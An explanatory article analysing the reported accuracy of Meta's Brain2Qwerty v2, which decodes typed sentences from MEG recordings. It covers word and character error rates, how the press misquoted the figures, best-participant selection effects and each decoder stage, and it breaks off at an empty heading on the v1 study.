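# Brain2Qwerty v2: how accurate it is and why results differ between participants

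## What was recorded and how errors are counted

Brain2Qwerty v2 is an AI system that reconstructs the sentence a person is typing from their brain's magnetic field, measured by sensors outside the head. Researchers at FAIR, Meta's AI research laboratory, built it with a hospital, universities and research institutes in France and Spain, and released it on 29 June 2026. The accompanying paper, *Accurate Decoding of Natural Sentences from Non-Invasive Brain Recordings* (Zhang, Levy and colleagues, 2026), reports that the system gets 39 percent of words wrong on average. The error rate for the best of the nine volunteers is 22 percent, hence the headlines about "up to 78 percent" accuracy.

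A neural network called the encoder turns the magnetic recording into a string of characters. A second network groups those characters into words, and a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce likely sentences) then generates the final text. Brain2Qwerty v1 appeared as a preprint in February 2025 and in *Nature Neuroscience* in June 2026. It required the exact time of every key press. Version 2 works from a continuous recording without those times.

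Meta published the training code for both versions along with the paper. According to Meta's *From Brain Waves to Words* (2026), its partner, the Basque Center on Cognition, Brain and Language (BCBL) in San Sebastián, is releasing the v1 recordings. BCBL's dataset, *DECOMEG*, is on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and datasets. It consists of about 262 gigabytes of v1 recordings from 35 Spanish speakers, under a licence that rules out commercial use. InfoQ's *Meta's Noninvasive Brain–Computer Interface Brain2Qwerty Achieves 61% Accuracy* (2026) calls the Hugging Face download "the training data", but it contains nothing from the nine v2 volunteers, whose recordings appear to be still unreleased in early December 2026. Other laboratories can therefore study the v2 code and run it on v1 data or their own recordings, but they cannot retrain it on the v2 recordings behind the 39 percent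 error rate.

### Magnetic and electrical recordings

Nerve cells that are active together produce small electric currents, which create magnetic fields. Two methods measure this activity without surgery. Electroencephalography (EEG) records the electrical signals with electrodes on the scalp, and magnetoencephalography (MEG) records the magnetic fields with sensors in a large helmet-shaped scanner around the head.

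The skull distorts EEG signals much more than MEG signals. Bone conducts electricity poorly, so the brain's currents weaken and spread sideways as they pass through it, and each EEG electrode picks up a mixture from a wide patch of brain. The magnetic fields that MEG measures pass through bone and tissue with very little distortion, as Dolan (2026) explains in *Scientists at Meta decode typed sentences from brain activity*. A sharper signal helps considerably with typing, because the decoder has to tell apart movements of neighbouring fingers. The v1 team tried both methods, and MEG gave fewer than half as many character errors as EEG. Version 2 uses only MEG, although InfoQ's article on v2 describes it as working with either method and quotes v1's results for both.

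The MEG scanner has to stand in a magnetically shielded room because the Earth's magnetic field and the fields of phones, power lines and Wi-Fi equipment are millions of times stronger than the brain's, according to Road to VR's *Meta’s Brain AI Takes a Step Closer to Telepathy*. The room keeps most of that interference out. Smaller sensors that work at room temperature already exist, but they need the shielding too. Keyboards can also cause interference from inside the room. Ordinary ones contain metal springs and electronics that disturb the recording, so the v1 volunteers typed on a custom model with non-magnetic silver springs.

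### The typing task

In a v2 trial, the volunteer hears a sentence, pauses briefly, and then types it from memory on a keyboard, without seeing the text on a screen. The decoder receives the brain signals recorded during typing and has to produce the sentence. *Meta's non-invasive brain-to-text AI is closing the gap with surgical implants*, an article in The Decoder, describes this procedure and reports that the useful activity comes mainly from the motor cortex, the strip of brain that controls voluntary movement.

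Nine healthy volunteers did this for about ten hours each. Together they typed about 22,000 sentences, or roughly 2,400 each, at about one every 15 seconds. The sentences were in English, according to *Text Without Typing*, an article in the newsletter The Batch.

The pace also gives a rough idea of sentence length, which is missing from both the paper's abstract and Meta's announcement. Even if the ten hours were all typing, each sentence took at most about 15 seconds on average. The v1 volunteers typed about 152 characters a minute, which comes to 38 characters in 15 seconds, or six or seven English words. This is only an estimate, since faster typists would have managed more, but it fits the one target sentence that The Decoder quotes, "cars are not allowed on this road", which has seven words.

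The volunteers move their fingers, and Meta describes them as "actively typing". A title like *Text Without Typing* or InfoQ's phrase about decoding sentences "from thoughts" can obscure this. Someone who is typing sends commands to the fingers and gets sensations back from them, so a recording of the typing phase will contain traces of both. A person with paralysed hands may produce some of the commands but gets little or none of the normal sensory feedback.

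The organisers of a competition in decoding speech from MEG conclude from this that there is "currently no clear path" to using typing-based decoding for patients who cannot move their fingers, and they therefore set the Brain2Qwerty models apart from speech interfaces (*The 2026 PNPL Competition*, 2026). Dolan cites a 2021 trial that provides some evidence to the contrary. A man with paralysed hands tried to write by hand, and an implant in his brain picked up enough to turn the attempts into text at 90 characters a minute. The motor cortex can therefore keep producing usable commands after the hand has stopped responding to them. But that implant recorded from inside the skull, and the v2 study included no one who was only attempting to type, so whether MEG could pick up such attempts well enough is an open question.

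The term "real-time" is also used loosely. Meta calls v2 a pipeline "capable of real-time sentence decoding", but The Decoder reports that v2 does not yet run in real time, though dropping the key-press times removes one obstacle. By that account, none of the nine volunteers saw their sentences decoded as they typed.

### Word error rate, character error rate and word accuracy

The standard measure for systems that produce text is the word error rate (WER). Madishetty (2026), in *Myovox*, a report on decoding speech from the muscles of the face, defines it as the fraction of words wrong after substitutions, insertions and deletions. As a formula:

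WER = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of substitutions (a wrong word in place of the right one), D the number of deletions (a word missing from the output) and I the number of insertions (an extra word in the output). N is the number of words in the correct sentence. A program counts the errors by lining up the output with the correct sentence in the way that needs the fewest corrections.

The character error rate (CER) is the same ratio with characters in place of words. Word accuracy, as Meta uses the phrase, is simply what remains:

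Word accuracy = 100 percent − WER

Suppose a volunteer types "the old man sold his boat in spring" and the decoder produces "the man sold his coat in early spring". The best alignment is this:

| | | | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | the | old | man | sold | his | boat | in | – | spring |
| Decoded | the | – | man | sold | his | coat | in | early | spring |
| Error | | deletion | | | | substitution | | insertion | |

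The correct sentence has eight words and there are three errors, so the WER is 3/8, or 37.5 percent, which is close to v2's average. Word accuracy is 62.5 percent.

Yet six of the eight words came out right, which is 75 percent. Word accuracy is lower because the extra "early" counts as an error, although it replaced nothing. The share of words that the decoder recovered is therefore word accuracy plus I/N, so for v2 it is at least 61 percent and probably a little more. *Text Without Typing* leaves out insertions when it describes WER as the percentage of words "guessed wrong".

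The correct version of the same sentence has 35 characters, including spaces. Losing "old" and its space counts as four errors, turning "b" into "c" as one, and adding "early" and a space as six, so the CER is 11/35, or 31 percent. The "coat" error affects one character in 35 (under 3 percent) but one word in eight (12.5 percent), because the word error rate counts a word with one wrong letter the same as any other wrong word.

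A CER cannot be converted into a WER without knowing how the wrong letters are spread across words. If each letter in a text of five-letter words independently has a 10 percent chance of being wrong, the chance that a whole word is right is 0.9 to the fifth power, or 59 percent, so about 41 percent of the words contain an error. If the same number of wrong letters were concentrated in completely garbled words, only 10 percent of the words would be wrong.

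Neither rate measures how much an error changes the meaning. Dropping "old" from a sentence counts as one word error, and so does dropping "not". A reader who sees "he sold his coat and sailed no more" may well guess that "coat" should be "boat", but the WER still counts the error.

WER can also exceed 100 percent, because N includes only the words in the correct sentence, while the decoder can insert any number of extra words. If the correct sentence is "stop there" and the output is "she stopped by the store", there are two substitutions and three insertions. Five errors divided by two words give a WER of 250 percent and a word accuracy of minus 150 percent.

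Cases like that make the average depend on how it is calculated. One method divides total errors by total words, and another takes the mean of the WERs for each sentence. For the two invented sentences above, the first method gives 8/10, or 80 percent, and the second gives 144 percent. Zhang and colleagues write only "average" in their abstract, without specifying the method. If the v2 sentences are all about as long as the pace of the sessions suggests, the two methods should give similar results.

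The size of the vocabulary matters more. Official rankings in the speech competition mentioned above use a list of 50 words, so a random guess would be right one time in 50 if every word were equally likely. Madishetty classes v2 as open-vocabulary, meaning that the decoder is not limited to a short list. A 39 percent WER is much harder to reach on that task than with 50 words to choose from, and the competition's organisers call the choice of vocabulary a key reason why results in the field are hard to compare.

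### Which sentences count

An error rate is informative only if it is measured on held-out sentences, which the researchers keep out of training. This is especially important when the system includes a language model. If the model was trained on a sentence, even as typed by a different volunteer, it may be able to complete it from a few correct letters, and the error rate will then partly reflect memorization. For v1, the team grouped similar sentences before dividing the data, as Dolan describes, which guards against near-copies appearing in both the training and held-out sets.

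For v2, neither the abstract nor Meta's announcement includes the number of held-out sentences or the rule for choosing them. The Decoder reports that the v2 sentences are far more varied than those of v1, which should make accidental repeats rarer, but without knowing the rule, readers can't rule them out.

Madishetty's work on facial muscles gives an idea of how much such choices can matter. Its corpus comes from one speaker and was split in the order of recording: 8,500 sentences for training, the next 760 for tuning the system and the last 400 for the final test. With the same decoder, the WER was about nine percentage points higher on the tuning sentences than on the test sentences. Exact repeats mattered far less. Leaving out the six test sentences that also occurred in the training text raised the error rate only from 18.53 to 18.75 percent. Version 2 has different recordings and a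 different decoder, so these numbers do not carry over to it, but a difference of nine points is large compared with many of the improvements that papers in this field report.

Meta trained v2 on sentences from all nine volunteers, each recorded for about ten hours, and the published error rates are for those same nine. The 39 percent figure therefore describes how well the system decodes people whose recordings it was trained on, not how well it would decode someone new.

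## The reported average and the best participant

The word error rate was 39 percent on average and 22 percent for the best participant, which means word accuracies of 61 and 78 percent. In a seven-word sentence, roughly the length estimated above, that is about 2.7 errors on average and 1.5 for the best participant.

Zhang and colleagues give the 39 percent in their abstract, but describe the best participant there only by the share of sentences decoded almost correctly. Meta's announcement gives the two accuracies, 61 and 78 percent, and The Decoder reports the 22 percent. Neither the abstract nor the announcement lists the other eight volunteers' scores or gives a confidence interval for the average. *Text Without Typing* reports an error rate of 47.8 percent for the median volunteer. None of the four sources gives the weakest volunteer's error rate, although The Decoder prints one of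 that person's decoded sentences.

### Where "up to 78 percent" came from

Meta's announcement gives the 61 percent average first, then 78 percent "for our best participant". Some of the press shortened this to "up to 78%". In Open Magazine's *Meta Unveils Brain2Qwerty v2 That Converts Thoughts Into Text Without Surgery*, the summary under the title describes the system as "achieving up to 78% accuracy", and the average appears only well down in the article. i-SCOOP's *Brain2Qwerty v2 turns brain activity into typed sentences* opens with "up to 78% word accuracy for the best participant", which at least makes clear that the number belongs to one person.

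Other outlets put the average first. Tom's Hardware's *Meta releases version two of its brain-computer interface* gives 61 percent and then "as much as 78%" for the best participant. The Next Web's *Meta’s AI reads typed sentences from the brain, no surgery required* (2026) gives the same figures in the same order, and Road to VR quotes Meta's sentence about the average before discussing the best participant. Full articles therefore usually included both figures, but Open Magazine's summary gave only the higher one, without indicating that it came from a single volunteer.

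The figure in "up to 78 percent" is the highest of the nine participants' personal averages. Many of the best participant's sentences were decoded with every word right, while others came out much worse than 78 percent. The mean for the whole group was 17 points lower. The study didn't show that other people could reach 78 percent with practice, because the volunteers didn't see the decoder's output as they typed and so couldn't learn which ways of typing it handled well.

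Open Magazine's summary also gives v2's result as "up to 78% accuracy" without specifying that this is word accuracy. The Decoder describes v1 as reaching "up to 80 percent character-level accuracy", so a reader comparing the two figures could wrongly conclude that v2 is slightly less accurate. According to Tom's Hardware, v1's best word accuracy was 48 percent.

For the best participant, v2 gets 28 percent of sentences right. Some readers may also mistake the 78 percent figure for this share.

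### Version 1 results quoted as version 2 results

Several articles on v2 quote a character error rate of 29 percent, which is a v1 result. Levy, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reported it in *Noninvasive decoding of typed sentences from human brain activity*, the *Nature Neuroscience* paper on v1. They recorded 35 volunteers, some with MEG (about 193,000 typed characters) and some with EEG (about 146,000). The average character error rate was 29 percent with MEG and 65 percent with EEG. With MEG, the best participant's rate was 18 percent and the weakest participant's was 47 percent.

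The Next Web reports v2's 61 and 78 percent correctly but then, like InfoQ, gives v1's 29 and 65 percent as if they came from the same experiment. It also writes that "the current design" needs the exact time of each keypress, a requirement that v2 removed. Dolan and The Decoder correctly attribute the 29 percent to v1. The two papers are easy to confuse because they came out on the same day, 29 June 2026, and share many authors and almost the same system name.

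The mistake changes the character error rate by only two points, since version 2's own rate is 31 percent, according to The Decoder. It matters more if a reader combines the 29 percent figure with v2's word error rate of 39 percent to work out how v2's wrong letters are spread across its words, because the two rates come from different volunteers, sentences and decoders. Attributing the EEG figure to v2 is more misleading, because it suggests that v2 has a tested version that works with scalp electrodes.

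The Next Web's summary line makes a similar mistake when it describes the 61 percent as "up from single digits". The single-digit figure is the 8 percent that Meta gives for other non-invasive methods, not v1. The article later says that v1 "topped out around 48 per cent". That is the score of v1's best participant, so it should be compared with the 78 percent of v2's best participant, not the 61 percent average.

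### How many sentences come out right

For someone trying to communicate, the share of usable sentences may matter more than the share of correct words. Published accounts differ on how many of the best participant's sentences had at most one word error. Meta writes "more than half", Zhang and colleagues write "half" in their abstract, and The Decoder, citing details from the paper, gives 47 percent. The Decoder adds that 28 percent were perfect.

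The abstract's "half" is compatible with either of the other figures, because 47 percent and 52 percent both round to a half. But Meta's "more than half" and The Decoder's 47 percent can't both be right if they describe the same count. The Decoder's wording, "at most one wrong word", doesn't explain the gap. Even if it ignores missing and extra words, that looser definition of an error would let more sentences qualify, so The Decoder's share should be larger than Meta's. Perhaps someone at Meta changed "half" to "more than half" when writing the announcement, or the two figures come from different training runs. The calculations below use 47 percent because it is more specific and comes with a matching figure for perfect sentences.

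The difference between 47 percent and "more than half" is small compared with the uncertainty in the measurement. Neither the abstract nor the announcement gives the number of sentences used to test the best participant. If it was 240, a tenth of what each volunteer typed, a share of 47 percent would have a margin of error of about six points either way, so the true share could be more than half.

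The two shares also contain information about how the errors are distributed. Suppose that each word had a 22 percent chance of being wrong, whatever happened to the words around it. An eight-word sentence would then be perfect with a probability of

0.78^8 = 0.14

and would have exactly one error with a probability of

8 × 0.22 × 0.78^7 = 0.31

The predicted total is 45 percent of sentences with at most one error, close to the reported 47 percent. But the decoder produced twice as many perfect sentences as the 14 percent predicted. Shorter sentences are easier to get completely right, so the next table repeats the calculation for sentences of six and seven words. The figures are rounded percentages of sentences.

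| | No errors | One error | Two or more errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors, six words | 23 | 38 | 39 |
| Independent errors, seven words | 18 | 35 | 48 |
| Independent errors, eight words | 14 | 31 | 55 |
| Best participant, from The Decoder | 28 | 19 | 53 |

None of the three lengths reproduces the last row. If errors were independent, sentences with one error should outnumber perfect ones by about two to one, but the best participant's results have fewer one-error sentences than perfect ones.

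Checking this doesn't require the true sentence length. If errors are independent, the ratio of one-error sentences to perfect sentences equals 0.28 (0.22/0.78) times the number of words in a sentence. The reported ratio is 19/28, or 0.68, which would require sentences of 2.4 words. If sentence lengths vary, the perfectly decoded sentences would still have to average 2.4 words. If Meta's version is right and the share with at most one error was, say, 52 percent, the required length rises only to three words. Real sentences like "cars are not allowed on this road" are much longer.

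Many of the decoded sentences have no errors, and the mistakes are concentrated in the rest. If the sentences averaged seven words, the 53 percent with two or more errors had about two and a half errors each, so more than a third of their words were wrong.

The language model is a likely reason. It chooses words that fit together, so a few correctly decoded words can help it correct the words around them, while a wrong guess can cause errors in the rest of the sentence. Recording quality may also vary between sentences, for instance when a volunteer moves or types unevenly. The published shares aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

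The Decoder gives an extreme example from the weakest participant. The person typed "cars are not allowed on this road", and the output was "had she not fallen down the stairs". Both sentences have seven words, and the only match is "not" in third place, so the word error rate is 6/7, or 86 percent. The output has a word accuracy of 14 percent but keeps none of the original meaning.

One benefit of clustering for a user is that more sentences have no errors. The best participant gets a perfect sentence 28 percent of the time, compared with about 18 percent for seven-word sentences if errors at the same rate were scattered. A user who could see the output and retype a sentence until it was right would need 3.6 attempts on average instead of 5.7. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, and a sentence that failed once is probably harder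 than most.

The drawback is that a listener may not notice the failures. If one letter is wrong and the output is "cars are hot allowed on this road", anyone can see the mistake and most people can guess the correction. But an incorrect output like "Had she not fallen down the stairs" is ordinary English, so only the person who typed the sentence would know it is wrong. A practical system would therefore need to let the user approve or reject each sentence before it reaches anyone else.

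At the average word error rate of 39 percent, if errors were independent, only 3 percent of seven-word sentences would be perfect and 17 percent would have at most one error. The real share of perfect sentences is probably higher because errors cluster in some sentences, but the abstract and the announcement give such figures only for the best participant.

### The best of nine

The 78 percent is the highest score among the nine people the researchers measured, and they reported it separately from the average. The gap between the best score and the average depends on how much people differ and on how many are measured, because a larger group is more likely to include someone whose brain signals are exceptionally easy to decode.

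If word error rates follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), the lowest of nine people's rates is on average about 1.5 standard deviations below the mean. The standard deviation measures how far a typical person is from the mean. Here the mean is 39% and the best participant's rate is 22%, a gap of 17 points, so the standard deviation would be roughly 17/1.5, or 11 points.

The next table uses that estimate to predict the best score in groups of other sizes. The decoder, the training and the average error rate of 39 percent are the same for every group size.

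| Number of volunteers | Expected word error rate of the best | Expected word accuracy of the best |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 29 percent | 71 percent |
| 9 | 22 percent | 78 percent |
| 20 | 18 percent | 82 percent |
| 50 | 13 percent | 87 percent |
| 100 | 10 percent | 90 percent |

With a hundred volunteers, the headline could have been "up to 90 percent" without the system being any better for anyone. The table leaves out the far larger amount of training data that a hundred volunteers would supply, which might improve the decoder. The same effect of group size distorts comparisons between studies that quote their best participants, unless the groups are of similar size.

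If error rates follow a symmetrical bell curve, the weakest of the nine participants would be as far above the mean as the best is below it, with an error rate of about 56 percent and a word accuracy of about 44 percent. If the weakest participant's real accuracy is close to that, "from 44 to 78 percent" would be a fairer headline than "up to 78 percent".

The standard deviation is uncertain because it is estimated from one extreme score. A best score 17 points below the mean would be unsurprising for a standard deviation anywhere between about 7 and 30 points. The scores may not follow a bell curve either. The median in *Text Without Typing* is 47.8 percent, well above the mean of 39 percent, while on a bell curve the two should be about equal. The v1 scores reported by Levy and colleagues were also lopsided, with the best participant 11 points below the average character error rate and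 the weakest 18 points above it. For large groups, the curve probably also predicts too low an error rate for the best person, because it allows values below zero. The lower rows of the table are therefore the least reliable.

Picking out the best score can also overstate that participant's accuracy, because whoever comes first has usually had some luck, such as an easy set of test sentences, and would tend to do slightly worse the next time. This effect is probably small here. With 240 test sentences per person, chance would typically move someone's word error rate by about two points, and the gap is 17 points. Most of the best participant's lead is therefore likely to be a real difference between people, or at least between their recordings.

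The average is also uncertain because it comes from only nine people. If the standard deviation is about 11 points, the 95 percent confidence interval around the 39 percent average is roughly 30 to 48 percent. Another nine volunteers, each recorded for ten hours and included in the training, could plausibly have produced an average several points better or worse with the same method.

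## Three decoders tested on the same recordings

The 39 percent average depends partly on which nine people took part. Comparing decoders on those nine people's recordings is less affected by this, because every decoder works with the same brains and the same sentences. Zhang and colleagues compared the encoder's raw characters, the encoder's output after correction by a simple statistical model, and the full system's output. The full system got the fewest words wrong but the most characters wrong.

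### From a continuous recording to characters

According to *Text Without Typing*, the encoder has two parts. The first is a convolutional network, which slides small filters along the signal to pick out short patterns. Its output goes to a conformer, which combines such filters with the attention mechanism used in language models, so it can relate moments that are far apart in the sentence. For each short stretch of the recording, the encoder produces an embedding (a list of numbers that summarises the signal there) and a probability for each character.

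v1 was simpler to train than v2. In *Brain-to-Text Decoding*, Lévy, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used the time and identity of every key press, so the network received one piece of recording per character and only had to identify that character. v2 is trained on whole recordings paired with whole sentences, so its encoder also has to determine how many characters there are and where each one occurs.

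The method that makes this possible is connectionist temporal classification (CTC), as Madishetty notes. At each time step the network can output a character or a "blank", which stands for no new character. A fixed rule then turns the sequence into text by merging identical neighbours and deleting the blanks. With three time steps, and a dash for the blank, five sequences produce the word "no":

n n o, n o o, – n o, n – o, n o –

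The probability of a text is the sum over all the sequences that produce it:

P(text | recording) = Σ p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T

Here p₁ is the probability of the sequence's first symbol at the first time step, and so on up to the last step, T. Take these invented probabilities:

| | n | o | blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Step 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Step 3 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The five sequences have probabilities of 0.216, 0.216, 0.054, 0.288 and 0.024, so the network gives the word a total probability of 0.80, even though no single timing reaches 0.30. Training raises this total for the correct sentence, whichever timing contributes most, so it doesn't require key-press times. Double letters need a blank between them, because "allowed" would otherwise become "alowed".

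### From characters to a sentence

The second network, the aligner, prepares the encoder's output for the language model. It transforms the character embeddings, splits them into words at the spaces the encoder predicted, and averages each group into one word embedding. Training moves this embedding towards the correct word's embedding in Qwen3, Alibaba's family of language models, and away from those of other words.

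According to *Text Without Typing*, the pull towards the correct word applies only where the encoder got the word right. But the aligner would be most useful where the encoder got it wrong, so it has to generalise from easy words to hard ones. The encoder's mistakes about spaces also carry over to the aligner. If the encoder misses the space between "on" and "this", the two words end up in one embedding.

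Qwen3-4B, the version of Qwen3 with about four billion parameters, receives the character string and the word embeddings and writes the sentence. The word embeddings come from the magnetic recording and can hold information that the character string has lost. For example, if the signal for one letter fits "r" and "t" almost equally well, the string contains only the better match, but the embedding may still reflect both. The Next Web compares this step to a phone predicting the next word, although a phone works from text alone.

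Zhang and colleagues adapted Qwen3-4B to this task with LoRA (low-rank adaptation). The method leaves the original model alone and adds a small trainable correction, called an adapter, to some of its weight matrices:

W′ = W + BA

W is the original matrix, and B and A are two much narrower ones. If W has 2,000 rows and 2,000 columns, it contains four million numbers, while an adapter with a width of ten contains 40,000. Training so few numbers suits a study with roughly 2,400 sentences per person, which is very little text for retraining a whole language model.

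The researchers trained one adapter for each volunteer and then averaged the nine. In the simplest version of averaging, the result is

W′ = W + (B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + … + B₉A₉) / 9

A correction that all nine adapters share keeps its full strength, while one that appears in a single adapter shrinks to a ninth of its strength. All the volunteers' sentences then go through the same language model, so the best participant's lead can't come from a personalized language model.

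### How much each stage contributes

The Decoder gives these averages for the three decoders, in percent:

| | Word error rate | Character error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder alone | 55 | 28 |
| Encoder with n-gram model | 43 | 26 |
| Full v2 system | 39 | 31 |

An n-gram model estimates how likely each character is after the few before it, using counts from a large collection of text. The one in v1 worked with sequences of nine characters from Spanish Wikipedia, according to *Reading Minds, No Brain Implant Required*, an article on the first system. The v2 sentences are in English, so they would need an English equivalent. Decoders of this kind usually search for the text with the highest combined score:

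score = log P(text | recording) + a × log P(text)

The first term comes from the encoder and the second from the n-gram model, and the researchers choose the weight, a. After "allowe", the letter "d" is far more common than "s", so the second term can outweigh a slightly higher score for "s" in the first.

*Text Without Typing* presents the 43 percent as v1's error rate, but Madishetty says it came from v2's own encoder with an n-gram model added. Only the correction method comes from v1, so the figure doesn't measure how v1 would have performed on these recordings.

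In a seven-word sentence, the n-gram model removes 0.84 word errors on average, and the full system removes another 0.28, or about one word in every three or four sentences. Zhang and colleagues list fine-tuning language models as one of the three main ways AI made their results possible. Its benefit over the much simpler n-gram model is four percentage points. Their abstract gives no confidence interval for that difference, but it should be more certain than either decoder's average because both were tested on the same recordings.

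A further test separates the language model's knowledge of English from the information in the word embeddings. Madishetty reports that when Zhang and colleagues gave the language model only the encoder's characters, it lowered the encoder's word error rate by about six points, which puts it at roughly 49 percent. This is worse than the n-gram model's 43 percent, probably because a search with an n-gram model can use the encoder's probabilities for second and third choices, which a finished character string no longer contains. Adding the word embeddings lowers the error rate another ten points, to 39 percent. Most of the full system's improvement over the encoder therefore seems to come from extra information in the recording, and a smaller part from the language model's ability to correct text.

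Madishetty concludes more generally that adding a language model to a weak encoder gains only a single-digit number of points. This fits the test with characters alone, but the n-gram model gained 12 points and the full system gained 16. Zhang and colleagues' own conclusion, that the quality of the encoder dominates the final result, is easier to defend. Madishetty's facial-muscle decoder also supports it, since a better encoder cut the word error rate from about 41 to 26 percent. Combining two encoders and having a language model choose among candidate sentences lowered the rate to 18.5 percent. It fell no further because the encoders often gave the correct words too little probability for them to appear among the candidates.

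### Why the character errors rise

The Decoder attributes the extra character errors to the language model's training, which rewards fluent sentences even when the brain signal gives little support for them. The model can repair a mostly correct sentence, but it may replace a badly garbled one altogether.

Repairing one letter can make a whole word correct, which lowers the word error rate more than the character error rate. Replacing a garbled word with an unrelated one can add several character errors, but it doesn't raise the word error rate because the word was already wrong.

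The failed sentence from the weakest participant can illustrate this. The correct sentence is "cars are not allowed on this road". The first output below is an invented version with ten letters replaced by their neighbours on the keyboard. The second is v2's real output.

| Output | Word error rate | Character error rate |
|---|---|---|
| czrd aee nkt aklosed pn thid rosf | 7/7, or 100 percent | 10/33, or 30 percent |
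| had she not fallen down the stairs | 6/7, or 86 percent | 18/33, or 55 percent |

The second output has a lower word error rate because "not" happens to match. But many readers could work out the road sentence from the first output, and nobody could from the second.

The averages also show that the full system gets fewer words wrong, but its wrong words resemble the correct ones much less. Dividing the character error rate by the word error rate and multiplying by the average word length estimates the number of character errors per wrong word. If words average five characters, counting the space, the encoder makes about 2.5 errors per wrong word (5 × 28/55), the n-gram version 3.0 and the full system 4.0.

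The n-gram model corrects short stretches of text and tends to stay close to the encoder's letters. The Decoder adds that the model "rarely produces a real word". That can't be true in general, since a word error rate of 43 percent means at least 57 percent of the words were correct, but it may be true of the sentences the model fails to repair.

Other systems that combine weak brain signals with language models have a more severe form of this problem. *Escaping the BLEU Trap* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes EEG decoders that rely so heavily on the language model that they write fluent text even without a meaningful signal. The gain from the word embeddings suggests that v2 uses its recordings, but its worst sentences can look much like the output of those decoders.

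### Which errors matter to a user

According to The Decoder, Zhang and colleagues consider the word and meaning scores more relevant than the character score because communication depends on getting the meaning across. They measure meaning with the semantic error rate, which is how far the output's meaning is from that of the correct sentence. The full system also does best on this measure, but none of The Decoder's article, the abstract and Meta's announcement gives the rates, so the size of its advantage is unclear.

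The Decoder doesn't give the formula either. Measures of this kind usually convert both sentences into embeddings, u and v, and calculate the angle between them:

semantic error = 1 − cos(u, v)

Identical sentences score 0, and the score rises as their meanings diverge. Single words can be compared in the same way. *Word-Level Error Analysis in Decoding Systems* (Huang, Patel and colleagues, 2025) assesses separately whether a word is exactly right and how far a wrong word is from the right one in meaning. If the correct word were "cars", "vehicles" would be a much smaller error in meaning than "stairs".

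Character and word error rates don't directly measure whether a decoded sentence keeps the original meaning. The sentence about the stairs has nothing to do with roads, but its character error rate is only 55 percent because any two English sentences share common letters and spaces. The paraphrase "Automobiles may not use this road" keeps the meaning but would get four of seven words wrong, a word error rate of 57 percent. InfoQ also reports that the system can correct users' typing mistakes, which most people would want even though the output then differs from the keys they pressed.

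But a meaning score can miss serious errors. Suppose the output were "cars are now allowed on this road", with "now" in place of "not". One letter is wrong, which gives a character error rate of 3 percent and a word error rate of 14 percent. A typical meaning score would probably also rate the output as close, because the topic and nearly all the words are the same. But a driver who relied on it would do the opposite of what the writer meant. The stairs sentence scores far worse on every measure, but it would at least sound odd in a conversation about parking.

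There is also a biological argument for decoding meaning, but it doesn't fit Version 2 well. Landau, Jayalath and Parker Jones (*The Semantic Bottleneck*, 2026) built an MEG decoder that first predicts the meaning of a whole sentence and then turns it into words. They expected this to work better than decoding individual words because the brain represents meaning across many regions and over longer periods, which should make it easier to detect in a noisy recording. Version 2's signal comes mainly from the motor cortex, so its recordings mostly provide evidence about which keys someone pressed, and much of the knowledge about which sentences make sense comes from the language model.

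The volunteers were also typing particular sentences. *Brain-to-Language Decoding*, a survey by Yang, Duan and colleagues (2026), argues that exact transcription and the reconstruction of meaning require different tests, even though both produce text. The general meaning may be enough for a remark about the weather, but names, addresses and medicine doses have to be exact. These are also the words that a language model is most likely to replace with more common ones.

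Readers can at least see that garbled text is wrong, and typing errors are often easy to correct. According to a ScienceBlog article on a brain implant that decodes finger movements for typing, confusing two neighbouring keys rarely produces another word that would fit. Handwriting decoders tend to confuse letters with similar shapes, such as "a" and "o", which more often produces a word that fits.

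When the decoder produces a fluent but wrong sentence, the user has to type the whole sentence again, which would take around 15 seconds at the study's typing pace. A practical system could ask the user to approve each sentence. It could also show the encoder's raw characters next to the finished text, or flag sentences where the two differ greatly.

Favoring word scores, as the paper does, is reasonable when choosing between the encoder alone and the full system, where the gap is 16 points. It is less convincing when choosing between the full system and the n-gram version, because the full system scores four points better on words but five points worse on characters, and its remaining errors are harder to spot. A better test would show people the output of both decoders and count how often they recover the intended sentence and how often they accept a wrong one. Neither the abstract nor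 Meta's announcement mentions such a test.

### Tuning by AI agents

Zhang and colleagues also used AI agents to improve the decoder. Three independent agents, based on Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.6, had the task of lowering the error rate by changing the code and running experiments, The Decoder reports. They found three changes that worked:

- Label smoothing changes the target during training. Instead of assigning a probability of 1 to the correct next piece of text, the target might assign 0.9 and spread the remaining 0.1 over all the alternatives. This discourages the model from becoming overconfident.
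- Modality dropout withholds one type of input at random during training, so that the model can't come to depend on that type alone.
- Shorter prompts cut down the text that accompanies the brain data when they enter the language model.

The prompts belong to the language model, and modality dropout probably does too, since that stage combines characters with word embeddings. If all three changes apply to the language model, and if the system would have beaten the encoder without them, they account for at most the 16 points between the encoder and the full system, and possibly far fewer. The Decoder reports that the agents beat a standard optimisation method "by a clear margin", but neither it, the abstract, nor Meta's announcement gives a figure.

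According to The Decoder, the improvements held up across all nine participants. The participants share an encoder and a language model, so their results aren't independent. A useless change would therefore help all nine by luck more often than once in 512 tries, the rate expected if each person had a separate, even chance of improving. Agents that run many experiments can also find settings that happen to suit the scoring sentences. A separate set of tuning sentences, like Madishetty's, guards against this, but The Decoder doesn't report which sentences the agents used. According to Meta, engineers chose the final training settings by hand, but this removes the problem only if they relied on sentences that the agents hadn't used.

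The agents failed when the researchers gave them an open-ended task. They rewrote large parts of the code, and most of the resulting computing jobs crashed. Their successful changes were all modest adjustments to an existing design, and two of them were well-known training techniques.

Agents can do more than adjust settings when someone has laid out the options in advance. *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (Li, 2026) analysed 10,469 experiments that two agents ran on detecting collisions in dashcam video. The agents chose from 108,000 possible configurations, and the choice of network architecture explained 94 percent of the variation in performance. In v2's open-ended task, the agents had to write working code for a new design before they could test it. Anthropic has released stronger models since Claude Opus 4.6, so current agents might get further with the same task.

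## Comparison with the first Brain2Qwerty

For v1, the researchers recorded almost four times as many people as for v2, but most of them for only about an hour. They also gave the decoder the time of every key press and counted its mistakes in characters, not words. Few results from the two studies can therefore be compared directly, and the average has hardly changed on the one measure they share.

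### The v1 study

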